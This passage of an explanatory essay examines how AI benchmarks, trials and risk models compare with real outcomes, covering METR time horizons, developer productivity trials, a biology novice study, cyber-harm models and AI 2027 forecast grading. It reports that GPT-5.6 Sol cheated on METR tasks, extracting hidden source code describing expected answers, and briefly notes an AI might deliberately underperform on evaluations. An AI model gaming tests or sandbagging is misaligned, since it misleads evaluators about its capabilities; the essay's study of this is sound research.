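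None of these choices reverses the upward trend. Opus 4.6's horizon is about 2.4 times that of Opus 4.5 by the standard method, and about 1.5 times on the private tasks alone. When METR enlarged its task set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The trend was upward with both sets and steeper with the new one. METR's author estimated that horizons grew about sixfold over the nine months to January 2026, more than any of these choices could explain.

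### When a model cheats on the test

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its usual setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
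|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest and lowest figures come from the same test runs and differ by a factor of at least 24. Excluding the cheating doesn't show which figure is right, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

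How to score a faked solution depends on what the estimate is for. An employer gains nothing from a faked solution, so counting it as a failure is reasonable when estimating usefulness. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so scoring it as a failure could underestimate its capability.

### A predicted speed-up and a measured slowdown

A randomized trial can measure an effect on work without using a benchmark. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI for each of the 246 tasks, and the developers recorded their working time. Because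 the tasks were fixed in advance, developers couldn't appear more productive by splitting a job into smaller pieces.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but AI increased it by 19% (95% interval 2% to 39%). Experts in economics and machine learning, who had received detailed information about the trial, were further off.

| Prediction | Change in time | Multiplicative error |
|---|---|---|
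| Economics experts | −39% | 1.95x |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.92x |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 1.57x |
| Naive baseline: no change | 0% | 1.19x |

The errors compare the predicted and measured ratios of time with AI to time without it. Even the developers, who were off by 1.57x, got the direction of the effect wrong. All three groups also did worse than the naive baseline. After using the tools in the study, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

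The result applies to a narrow setting. The developers knew their projects well, and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, with high standards for new work. The developers used AI tools from the first half of 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues say that AI could still be useful in other settings and that later models might speed up even these developers.

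An earlier trial at Google found the opposite effect. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex task and estimated in *How much does AI impact development speed?* that AI cut their time by about 21%, with a wide interval. The two trials used different tasks and tools, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that a single percentage for "the effect of AI on programming" would be misleading.

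### Why the follow-up is hard to interpret

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

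These estimates are probably too low because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

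Holding back tasks from a trial can make the measured saving much too low. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI cuts the time by 5% on six of them and by 80% on the other four. Over all ten, AI saves 35% of the time. If the developer holds back the four tasks that AI speeds up most and submits only the other six, the trial will show a saving of 5%.

The recorded times were also less reliable than before. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while waiting for an agent, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. One developer didn't complete any of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

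*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes the trial's data and reports an overall speed-up of about 6% as measured, or about 20% after adjusting for missing tasks and developers. The author deliberately chose assumptions that favor a large speed-up, so 20% is not a best guess. METR believes that by early 2026 AI was helping developers more than its first trial had found, but it calls its new data very weak evidence of how much more. The 19% slowdown in the first trial is therefore useful for testing predictions made in early 2025, but it is a poor estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed now.

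### Novices in a biology laboratory

Benchmarks had also suggested that AI could help beginners with dangerous biology. Leading models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, developing laboratory procedures and working out why experiments had failed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helped people in practice. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All participants could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use leading AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

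The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, but there were so few successes that the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Even if AI had doubled the number of successes from five to ten, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

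Other outcomes from the same trial look more favorable to AI:

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They calculated the pooled estimate of 1.42 after seeing that there were few successes, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance. Still, the pattern suggests a modest benefit that the count of complete sequences was too coarse to detect.

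The benchmark scores didn't imply any particular ratio, so there is no multiplicative error to calculate. Knowing that a model beats experts at answering questions isn't enough to predict how many beginners will finish a procedure with its help. That prediction also requires assumptions about whether beginners ask the right questions, recognize wrong answers and have the necessary manual skill. An estimate of a fivefold increase in success would have been well above the trial's upper limit of 2.62. But the trial's results are consistent with both no effect and a twofold increase, and that difference matters for risk models that use such numbers.

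The participants' experience partly explains the gap. In molecular cloning, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, the AI models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

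### Counting code, counting releases

Outside a trial, companies usually measure productivity with whatever their software records. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes the change part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026 and got very different results depending on what it compared.

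| Comparison | Increase |
|---|---|
| Pull requests in the whole company | 3.1x |
| Merged pull requests per engineer | 2.31x |
| Pull requests written per active developer | 2.09x |
| Estimated effect of AI on each developer | 1.72x |
| The same, excluding changes common to all developers each month | 1.46x |
| The immediate effect of starting to use AI | about 1.12x |

The first row includes growth in the number of people writing code. The second and third rows are averages per person, but they still include the effects of every other change at the company. The last three are meant to isolate the effect of AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after adopting it with the change over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer's output rises by 60% and the coworkers' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect is 1.6 / 1.1, or about 1.45x. He and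 colleagues take 1.46x as their main estimate. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI, gave about 1.14x and 1.18x, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

When managers start counting pull requests, developers can also change what they put in them. He and colleagues looked for signs that developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed low, so there is no clear sign that quality fell. But none of these measures shows how much the additional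 code accomplished.

The effect also varied within the company. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could easily be due to chance. This fits the poor results Becker and colleagues found in large, long-established projects, although the tools and the measure of productivity were different.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap between activity and finished products. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Someone who estimated releases from the largest increase in activity would correctly predict a rise, but would expect 2.8 times as many releases as without AI instead of 1.3 times as many, overestimating them by a factor of about 2.2.

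Workers' own estimates show a similar spread. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of work was 1.4x to 2x, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some low-value work very quick. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data that would once have taken days but hardly matters to the project.

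The survey answers may also be too high. In the 2025 trial, developers who thought AI had cut their time by 20% had actually taken 19% longer, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's 3x by that factor would give 2x. But the factor comes from 16 people using older tools, and nobody knows whether the survey's respondents overestimate by the same amount. METR's own staff, who know the earlier result well, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

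### When trials lag behind the models

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that trial results describe outdated models, because recruiting people, running a trial and analyzing the results can take a year. The biology trial used models from mid-2025 and appeared in February 2026. People also need time to learn how to use the tools. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the estimated gain grew from about 1.5x three months after a developer started using AI to 2x after nine months, so a short trial would have missed much of it. As more people refuse to work without AI, trials also lose the participants who benefit most.

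This reply is a good reason to expect larger effects today than the old trials found. METR's second trial gives it some support. The 16 developers in the first trial took 19% longer with AI, while the ten of them who returned for the second took an estimated 18% less time. But the reply supports only the direction of the change, and doesn't show that a benchmark can predict its size. The ratios of time with AI to time without it in the two groups, 1.19 and 0.82, differ by a factor of about 1.45, while METR's time horizons grew about sixfold over roughly the same period. Selection effects probably make the developers' improvement look smaller than it was, but there is no reason to expect a sixfold longer horizon to make work six times faster.

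Older trials can also overstate the effect in other workplaces. The company that He and colleagues studied put no limits on AI use and encouraged experiments, so they regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Developers at a company with older code or a tighter budget might gain much less, even with better models.

METR is considering several ways to get more current measurements. Shorter, better-paid trials might persuade more people to work without AI. Giving all participants the same tasks would stop them from holding tasks back, but assigned tasks are more like benchmarks than real jobs are. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also prevent this, but it would make refusals more common and small effects harder to detect.

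## From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

Researchers can't run a controlled trial in which only some criminals get AI, so they build risk models to estimate how much damage criminals will do with it. They split the damage into factors that an expert can estimate, then judge how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given benchmark score. In December 2025, the risk-management organization SaferAI published nine such models of cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents the results, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) explains the method.

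### Building the model

The modelers begin by choosing scenarios, each of which specifies a type of attacker, a type of target and a kind of attack. Hundreds of combinations are possible, so they kept nine that were realistic, mostly had precedents and seemed likely to change with AI. The nine range from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each scenario has the same basic formula:

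expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

An attack's probability of success is itself the product of its steps' probabilities, because the attack fails if any necessary step fails. The modelers take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and estimate each step's probability assuming the previous steps succeeded.

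They then fill in the baseline, meaning the damage without useful AI, from crime statistics, case studies and surveys. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, the baseline is

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Some of these inputs rest on rough reasoning. The $0.8 million consists of about $650,000 in recovery costs and $165,000 in ransom. The ransom figure assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. To get that average, the modelers started from a survey that gave a typical payment of $106,000 for companies of this size. They treated this as a median and multiplied it by about five, the ratio of mean to median in an earlier year's ransom demands.

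The modelers next connect the factors to AI capability using two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The modelers rank the tasks by difficulty and select five from each benchmark. For each selected task, experts estimate what each factor's value would be if that were the hardest task an AI could reliably solve. Anyone can then use these answers to convert a new AI's benchmark results into estimates of the factors.

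This connection is stronger for some factors than for others. Neither benchmark tests the ability to manipulate people, which matters in several scenarios. The modelers link ransom payments to Cybench because some of its tasks involve cryptography, but they suspect payments have little to do with either benchmark.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They discussed their answers, then revised them. A single scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert, so they covered only the ransomware scenario above. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

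A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the estimates. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this 100,000 times produces a distribution of expected annual damage. Using the same expert for all the values in a run preserves correlations between estimates, since an expert who expects AI to help attackers greatly in one respect may expect it to help in others too.

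### One model's output

For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, the simulated experts' estimates produce these totals:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Solves both benchmarks completely | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The range shows how unsure the simulated experts are about the average yearly damage. Nobody has a record of how far such estimates have been from measured outcomes, so the range doesn't show that.

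The most likely value of $103 million is almost the same as the baseline of $102 million, but this doesn't show that AI adds nothing, because the two figures are different statistics. The modelers got the baseline by multiplying best guesses, whereas the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution. These two methods can give very different results. For the probability of success, multiplying the most likely values of its steps gives 11%, but the most likely value of the simulated product is only 1.6%.

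Murray and colleagues therefore measure uplift by comparing means. By that measure, the human experts predicted much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Most of the disagreement was about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower.

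Even the direction of an effect can depend on how the simulated experts express their uncertainty. Seven of the nine models show more damage with the best AI of October 2025, and two show less. The simulated experts did think that AI tools might mislead or slow down some attackers. But they also gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean. For quantities, the method calculates

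mean = (lowest possible value + 4 × most likely value + highest possible value) / 6

Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10, with limits of 5 and 105, so the mean is 25. An estimator says that with AI the number is most likely 12, with limits of 8 and 20. The mean falls to about 13, even though the estimator raised the most likely number.

The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, but considers them useful for relative and directional questions, such as which defenses to improve first. Ratios are more trustworthy than totals because some errors cancel out. If the estimates assume that 10 groups carry out these attacks but 50 do, the damage estimates with and without AI are both five times too low, and the ratio between them is still right. The error doesn't cancel out in comparisons between different scenarios, or between one scenario and a fixed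 limit. Human and simulated experts also disagree tenfold about the ratio itself, so the relative results aren't secure either.

### How errors multiply

The nine models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could add the probability of getting such access as a fifth factor. Suppose each of the five estimates is off by 2x, in an unknown direction.

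If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the typical error of the product is

2^√5 ≈ 4.7x

If all five estimates are off by 2x in the same direction, their product is off by 2⁵, or 32x. If the errors are independent, and each estimate is equally likely to be twice or half the true value, the product is still off by 32x in one case out of 16, by 8x in five, and by 2x in the other 10.

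Partly related errors fall between these extremes. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ on the logarithmic scale, the typical error is 2 raised to the power √(5 + 20ρ):

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the product |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7x |
| 0.2 | 8x |
| 0.5 | 15x |
| 1 | 32x |

A correlation of only 0.2 nearly doubles the typical error, and there are several reasons to expect some. Evaluators may fail to bring out everything an AI can do, or the AI may deliberately underperform. Either would make the benchmark score too low and could lower every factor that depends on it. Murray and colleagues expect this problem to outweigh all others once models include it. A shared data source can also make errors correlate. The ransomware model takes both ransoms and recovery costs from surveys that asked some companies about their most serious attack, so both may be too high.

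The factors can also influence each other. If attacks become easier, more criminals will probably attempt them, but the models leave this out. Suppose AI is equally likely to result in 10 groups with a 2% success rate or 50 groups with a 10% success rate. Multiplying the average number of groups by the average success rate gives 30 × 6%, or 1.8 successes per round of attempts. The correct average is 2.6, 44% higher.

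Small errors in the estimated probabilities of an attack's steps also compound. The ransomware model has nine steps that can fail. If the estimate for every step is 10% too high, the estimated overall probability of success is 2.4 times too high, even though an expert looking at any single step would see little wrong.

### Checking the factors against outcomes

Each factor has at least one kind of data that could test it, but all of the data have serious gaps.

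| Quantity | Possible outcome data | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Police cases and leaked records | Criminals hide their organizations |
| Attempts per attacker | Attack logs from security firms and large companies | Many failed or undetected attempts leave no public record |
| Probability of success | Cyber-range tests and trials with and without AI | A test network is not a real company |
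| Damage per success | Victim surveys, insurance claims and ransom payments | Victims keep quiet, and rare losses can be enormous |
| Access to the AI | Audits of a developer's safeguards | Much of the data may not be public |
| Total damage | Estimates of the cost of cybercrime | The plausible range is about tenfold |

Murray and colleagues compare their ransomware baseline with one recorded total. The baseline implies that each group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If roughly 3,000 people worldwide carry out such attacks and all earn about the same, ransoms should total about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024, about 1.4 times the estimate.

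This is encouraging, but the check is limited. The modelers scaled up from 100 criminals to 3,000, so their estimate of ten groups cancels out and isn't tested. The comparison leaves out recovery costs, which make up about 80% of the damage. The ransom total would also be the same if groups made twice as many attempts and succeeded half as often. The check covers only the baseline, so it provides no evidence about the effect of AI.

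A cyber range, a simulated network that an AI can attack safely, provides more direct evidence about success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from a range with a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed the whole attack in none of ten attempts. Two months later, GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. Because there were so few attempts, the 95% interval for Mythos Preview's success rate runs from about 26% to 88%, and an earlier report had given three successes in ten. The rate also depends on how much computation the evaluators allow. A range can therefore show that a capability has appeared, but it gives only a rough success rate for one artificial network.

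The damage factor is hard to check because a few extreme cases can determine the average. Suppose a typical successful attack costs $0.8 million, but one in 1,000 costs an extra $1 billion. The true average is then $1.8 million. The ransomware baseline implies 128 successful attacks a year, so about 88% of years would have no extreme case, and the recorded average in those years would be $0.8 million. A modeler who had correctly estimated $1.8 million would seem to have overestimated by more than a factor of two. Murray and colleagues recommend modeling such extreme losses separately.

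### Why incident records are hard to use

Cybercrime records miss many cases. Attackers mostly publicize their successes, companies hide attacks to protect their reputations, and victims can't report attacks they didn't notice. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues use a GovAI estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

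The GovAI figure is about 30 times the FBI's, but the two differ in scope. GovAI's estimate covers the whole world and includes spending on defense, while the FBI adds up the losses people report to it, so the ratio doesn't measure what share of their losses victims report. The GovAI figure also leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. Comparing a prediction with either figure makes sense only if both count the same kinds of harm.

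Trends in reported attacks would be accurate if the reporting rate stayed constant, but reporting rates change. If there are 1,000 attacks a year and a new law raises the share that victims report from 10% to 30%, recorded attacks would rise from 100 to 300 even though the actual number hadn't changed. Laws such as California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act require developers to report some AI incidents. These requirements should improve the data over time, but they could make the first few years look worse than they were.

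Definitions can also become outdated when criminals change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them. A database that counts only attacks with encryption would record a decline even if the damage stayed the same.

Working out how much of a change is due to AI is harder still. Between two annual reports, attackers get better AI, defenders get better tools, and police may break up a large gang. If AI doubles the number of successful attacks and better defenses halve it, the recorded number will stay the same. Murray and colleagues point out that AI capability and crime statistics both change over time, so it is difficult to tell how much one affects the other. They advise researchers who try to measure this effect to record the best open and closed models available at each date, since criminals can use the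 two kinds in different ways.

Some incident reports mention AI explicitly, and a language model can sort through reports much faster than people can. But when few cases involve AI, false alarms can inflate the count, as they can when an automated judge looks for rare violations. Experts therefore need to check a sample of the reports, including some that the model didn't flag.

Broad totals can also be too coarse to test a narrow prediction. A tenfold rise in the ransomware scenario would add about $0.9 billion a year, which is 5.5% of the losses reported to the FBI and less than 0.2% of the GovAI estimate. An increase of that size would not show clearly in either figure. To test the prediction, researchers would need records of ransomware attacks on companies of this size.

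### Calibrating a safety threshold

Anterola and colleagues use a risk model to propose minimum safety thresholds that would apply to every AI company. Their cyber model divides attacks into ten types and calculates the harm from each with and without AI. They multiply the additional harm by an exposure factor that depends on how the AI is released. The factor is 1 when anyone can pay to use the AI through the developer's servers, less than 1 when access is restricted, and possibly more than 1 when anyone can download it.

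The researchers describe the model as calibrated with public incident data, and the data do determine its overall size. They adjusted the baseline values for the ten types until the total was $500 billion. As with the engineers' models, agreement with a number used for fitting is not evidence of accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the other inputs, including the exposure factors, are largely their own assumptions.

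With AI as capable as Mythos Preview and public access, the model gives $67.9 billion of additional harm a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, the amount of property damage that California's law treats as catastrophic. (The law refers to a single incident, so they use its figure only as a rough reference for annual harm.) To bring the expected harm down to $1 billion, restrictions would have to reduce exposure to

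1 / 67.9 ≈ 1.5% of its level under public access

If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, the additional harm is $13.6 billion and the limit on exposure is 7.4%. If it costs $1 trillion, the figures are $136 billion and 0.74%. The conclusion about public access is the same across this range, because the estimated harm is always far above $1 billion. But whether a particular system of restricted access is safe enough depends on the true cost of cybercrime.

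This comparison varies only the baseline, but the conclusion is much more sensitive to a separate assumption about the effect of AI. The extra $67.9 billion is a 14% increase on $500 billion, so if the model overestimates the ratio of harm with AI to harm without it by a factor of 1.14, the additional harm is zero. The model also leaves out how AI helps defenders. Nearly three quarters of the additional harm comes from common attacks such as phishing, and the researchers believe defensive AI is already well developed against these.

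Their proposed cyber threshold, which doesn't depend on the dollar figures, would require extra safeguards once an AI can complete the whole attack on the cyber range with a fixed amount of computation. To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, the rule requires the lower confidence limit on the success rate to be above zero. But with the standard interval they name, a single success is enough to put that limit above zero. An AI with a true success rate of 5% would therefore trigger the rule in about 40% of ten-attempt tests. Requiring a higher lower limit, such as 5%, would avoid this, but that choice would need to be justified.

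For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to set any quantitative threshold. They list the stages of an attack but don't estimate how often attacks would occur or how many people they would harm. Most existing tests measure knowledge and planning. The later stages depend on physical materials and practical skill, and there are no generally accepted tests of AI's contribution to them. The laboratory trial with novices addressed part of this gap, but its main result was consistent with both a large decrease and a large increase in success.

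The historical record provides only a loose upper limit on how often attacks happen. If no attack of a certain kind has happened in 30 years and the risk has been constant, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound of about one attack every ten years. Any lower estimate is consistent with the record, and the bound no longer applies if AI changes the risk.

### Useful numbers or false precision

One argument for stating such uncertain numbers is that people can find out when they are wrong. A company can defend the claim that its AI could "significantly" help criminals after almost any outcome, whereas a model's prediction of a tenfold rise in damage can be checked against measured harm. Murray and colleagues say that finding no effect in consistently measured harm would be strong evidence against the model and a reason to review its estimates.

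Numerical estimates also help experts see where they disagree. Murray and colleagues publish their uncertain estimates for this reason, so that experts can refine them together. Two experts might both call a risk "serious" while one expects twice as many attackers and the other expects twenty times as many. Once they write down their estimates, they can debate that difference, and evaluators can choose tests that would settle it. Reviewers can also catch mistakes that would be very hard to spot if each probability were described only as "likely". In a small experiment with only one expert reviewer, the SaferAI team gave him twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately falsified, and he objected to all three.

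A company that releases an AI has in effect decided that the expected harm is acceptable, even if it refuses to estimate that harm. Writing down an estimate lets outsiders examine the decision.

The argument against these estimates is that elaborate calculations make guesses look like measurements. Running 100,000 simulations reduces the calculation's random error but adds no information about criminals. SaferAI's results table gives the most likely damage from ransomware to a hundredth of a cent, although the top of the range around that figure is 200 times the bottom. The team's comparisons of human and simulated experts show whether the estimators agree, but Murray and colleagues accept that they could all be wrong.

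People may also repeat a number without its warnings. Anterola and colleagues reused probabilities from the SaferAI ransomware model for a different kind of attack. They labeled these probabilities as placeholders and kept them out of their main totals, but a busy official or journalist may be less careful. A precise figure can also draw attention away from risks that nobody has modeled, such as new kinds of attack.

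Critics can also challenge the argument about refutation, because an estimate that fits every outcome is no more informative than the word "significantly". A range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion is compatible with almost any outcome, much as a poor engineering model can pass a test when the experiment is noisy. The models also leave out improvements in defense, so if the expected tenfold rise did not happen, the modelers could say that defenders had improved.

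The critics are right about the current evidence. Neither SaferAI paper compares a predicted effect of AI on crime with a measured one, so nobody knows how large the errors are. But this is a reason to test the estimates, and only fairly specific estimates can be tested. Until someone tests them, it is reasonable to use the models to decide what to measure next, but not to use their dollar totals as release limits.

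The best test would check individual factors, because they are easier to observe than total damage. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions for trials that compare cyber tasks done with and without AI, which they consider probably the least noisy test available. They also say that one of their ransomware models predicts a large rise in attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and that security companies should be able to see this rise. For a fair test, they would have to state in advance how large a rise they expect, over what period, and whether that figure accounts for better defenses.

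Registering all four factors for all nine scenarios would give 36 predictions. If the 90% ranges are well calibrated, about 32 of them should contain the measured outcome. If only 25 did, the ranges would probably be too narrow. The test should also penalize very wide ranges, since a forecaster could capture every outcome with ranges like zero to a trillion dollars.

The predictions would also need to be more accurate than simple alternatives, such as assuming no change or extending the recent trend in each factor. Several years of such results would greatly weaken the critics' charge of false precision, but if the predictions did no better than the trend, the expert panels and simulations would not be worth their cost. The same data could show whether human or simulated experts were more accurate in the ransomware scenario, where their predictions are far enough apart for even a rough measurement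 to show which was closer.

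## Forecasts of AI progress against what happened

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than estimates of crime because many specify a date and either a benchmark score or a sum of money. Several groups of forecasters have published both their forecasts and the outcomes.

### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progresses from unreliable assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group judged most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace. Measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace.

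The qualitative grades are the group's own judgments, and some of the predictions were easy. The group acknowledges that the scenario's account of how developers train a model to follow a written specification was already true in April 2025. Other predictions were riskier. The scenario describes AI agents as impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, which the group considers broadly accurate. It also puts the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group now estimates the real lead at zero to two months.

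For a single quantity, one can calculate the pace as

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time reality took

In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication, so its valuation grew at roughly 0.4 times the predicted pace.

The group then uses the overall pace to stretch the rest of the scenario:

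new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) / pace

In the scenario, AI automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months, until late 2027. The group expects slower growth in computing power and research staff, and adjusting for this moves its estimate to mid-2028.

The 65% pace depends on how the group averages its results. It first averages within categories such as computing power and revenue, then across categories, which gives 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The group has good reason to average by category, because it is mainly unsure what a given amount of computing power will achieve. But the choice affects the forecast, since the implied date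 for automated coding moves from spring 2028 at a pace of 58% to spring 2027 at 84%.

An average also hides how differently the quantities behaved:

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

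The benchmark score started at 72% and rose 2.5 points, compared with a predicted rise of 13. The group reports two grades for its forecast of METR's 80% time horizon. The horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's 2025 forecasting model, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph it originally published, which contained an error.

The grade for uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, is also hard to interpret. Nobody measures uplift regularly, so the outcome is itself partly a guess. The AI Futures Project blames its low grade mainly on a starting estimate that was too high. It wrote the scenario before METR published the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. It has since lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, and its estimate for late 2025 is now about the same as its original starting estimate. Such an error can hide real progress. Suppose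 a forecaster thinks AI makes people 30% faster and predicts 60% within a year, but the true figure rises from 10% to 30%. Measured against her forecast, progress was zero, although the speed-up tripled when she had expected it to double.

In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and found that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with about 75% as its preferred summary figure. Part of the change may come from grading a different set of predictions, since the group dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor one for SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It also concluded that the scenario's section on mid-2026, in which China's government consolidates the country's AI projects, appears to be wrong.

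The group's largest quantitative error was about how much the public cares about AI. The survey it had chosen as the measure showed no increase. The group wonders whether another measure would have been better, since AI seems much more prominent than a year ago. It may be right, but a forecast can't fail if forecasters can replace the measure after seeing the result.

Stretching the scenario's timeline by a single factor can't fit both revenue, which was early, and the valuation, which was late. The scenario's most important claim, that progress will accelerate sharply once AI can automate coding, is also still untested. The pace measured before that point provides little evidence about whether the acceleration will happen or how large it will be.

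### A survey of 2025 forecasts

In a larger test, a survey asked 421 people, mostly early in their careers, to predict AI's progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. The table adds the multiplicative errors of these forecasts and of a forecast of no change. A model called o3 raised some of the starting values while the survey was open, and the table uses the later values.

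| Quantity, end of 2025 | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast error | "No change" error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.03x | 1.9x |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.09x | 1.13x |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.3x | 2.3x |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.2x | 3.0x |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02x | 1.7x |
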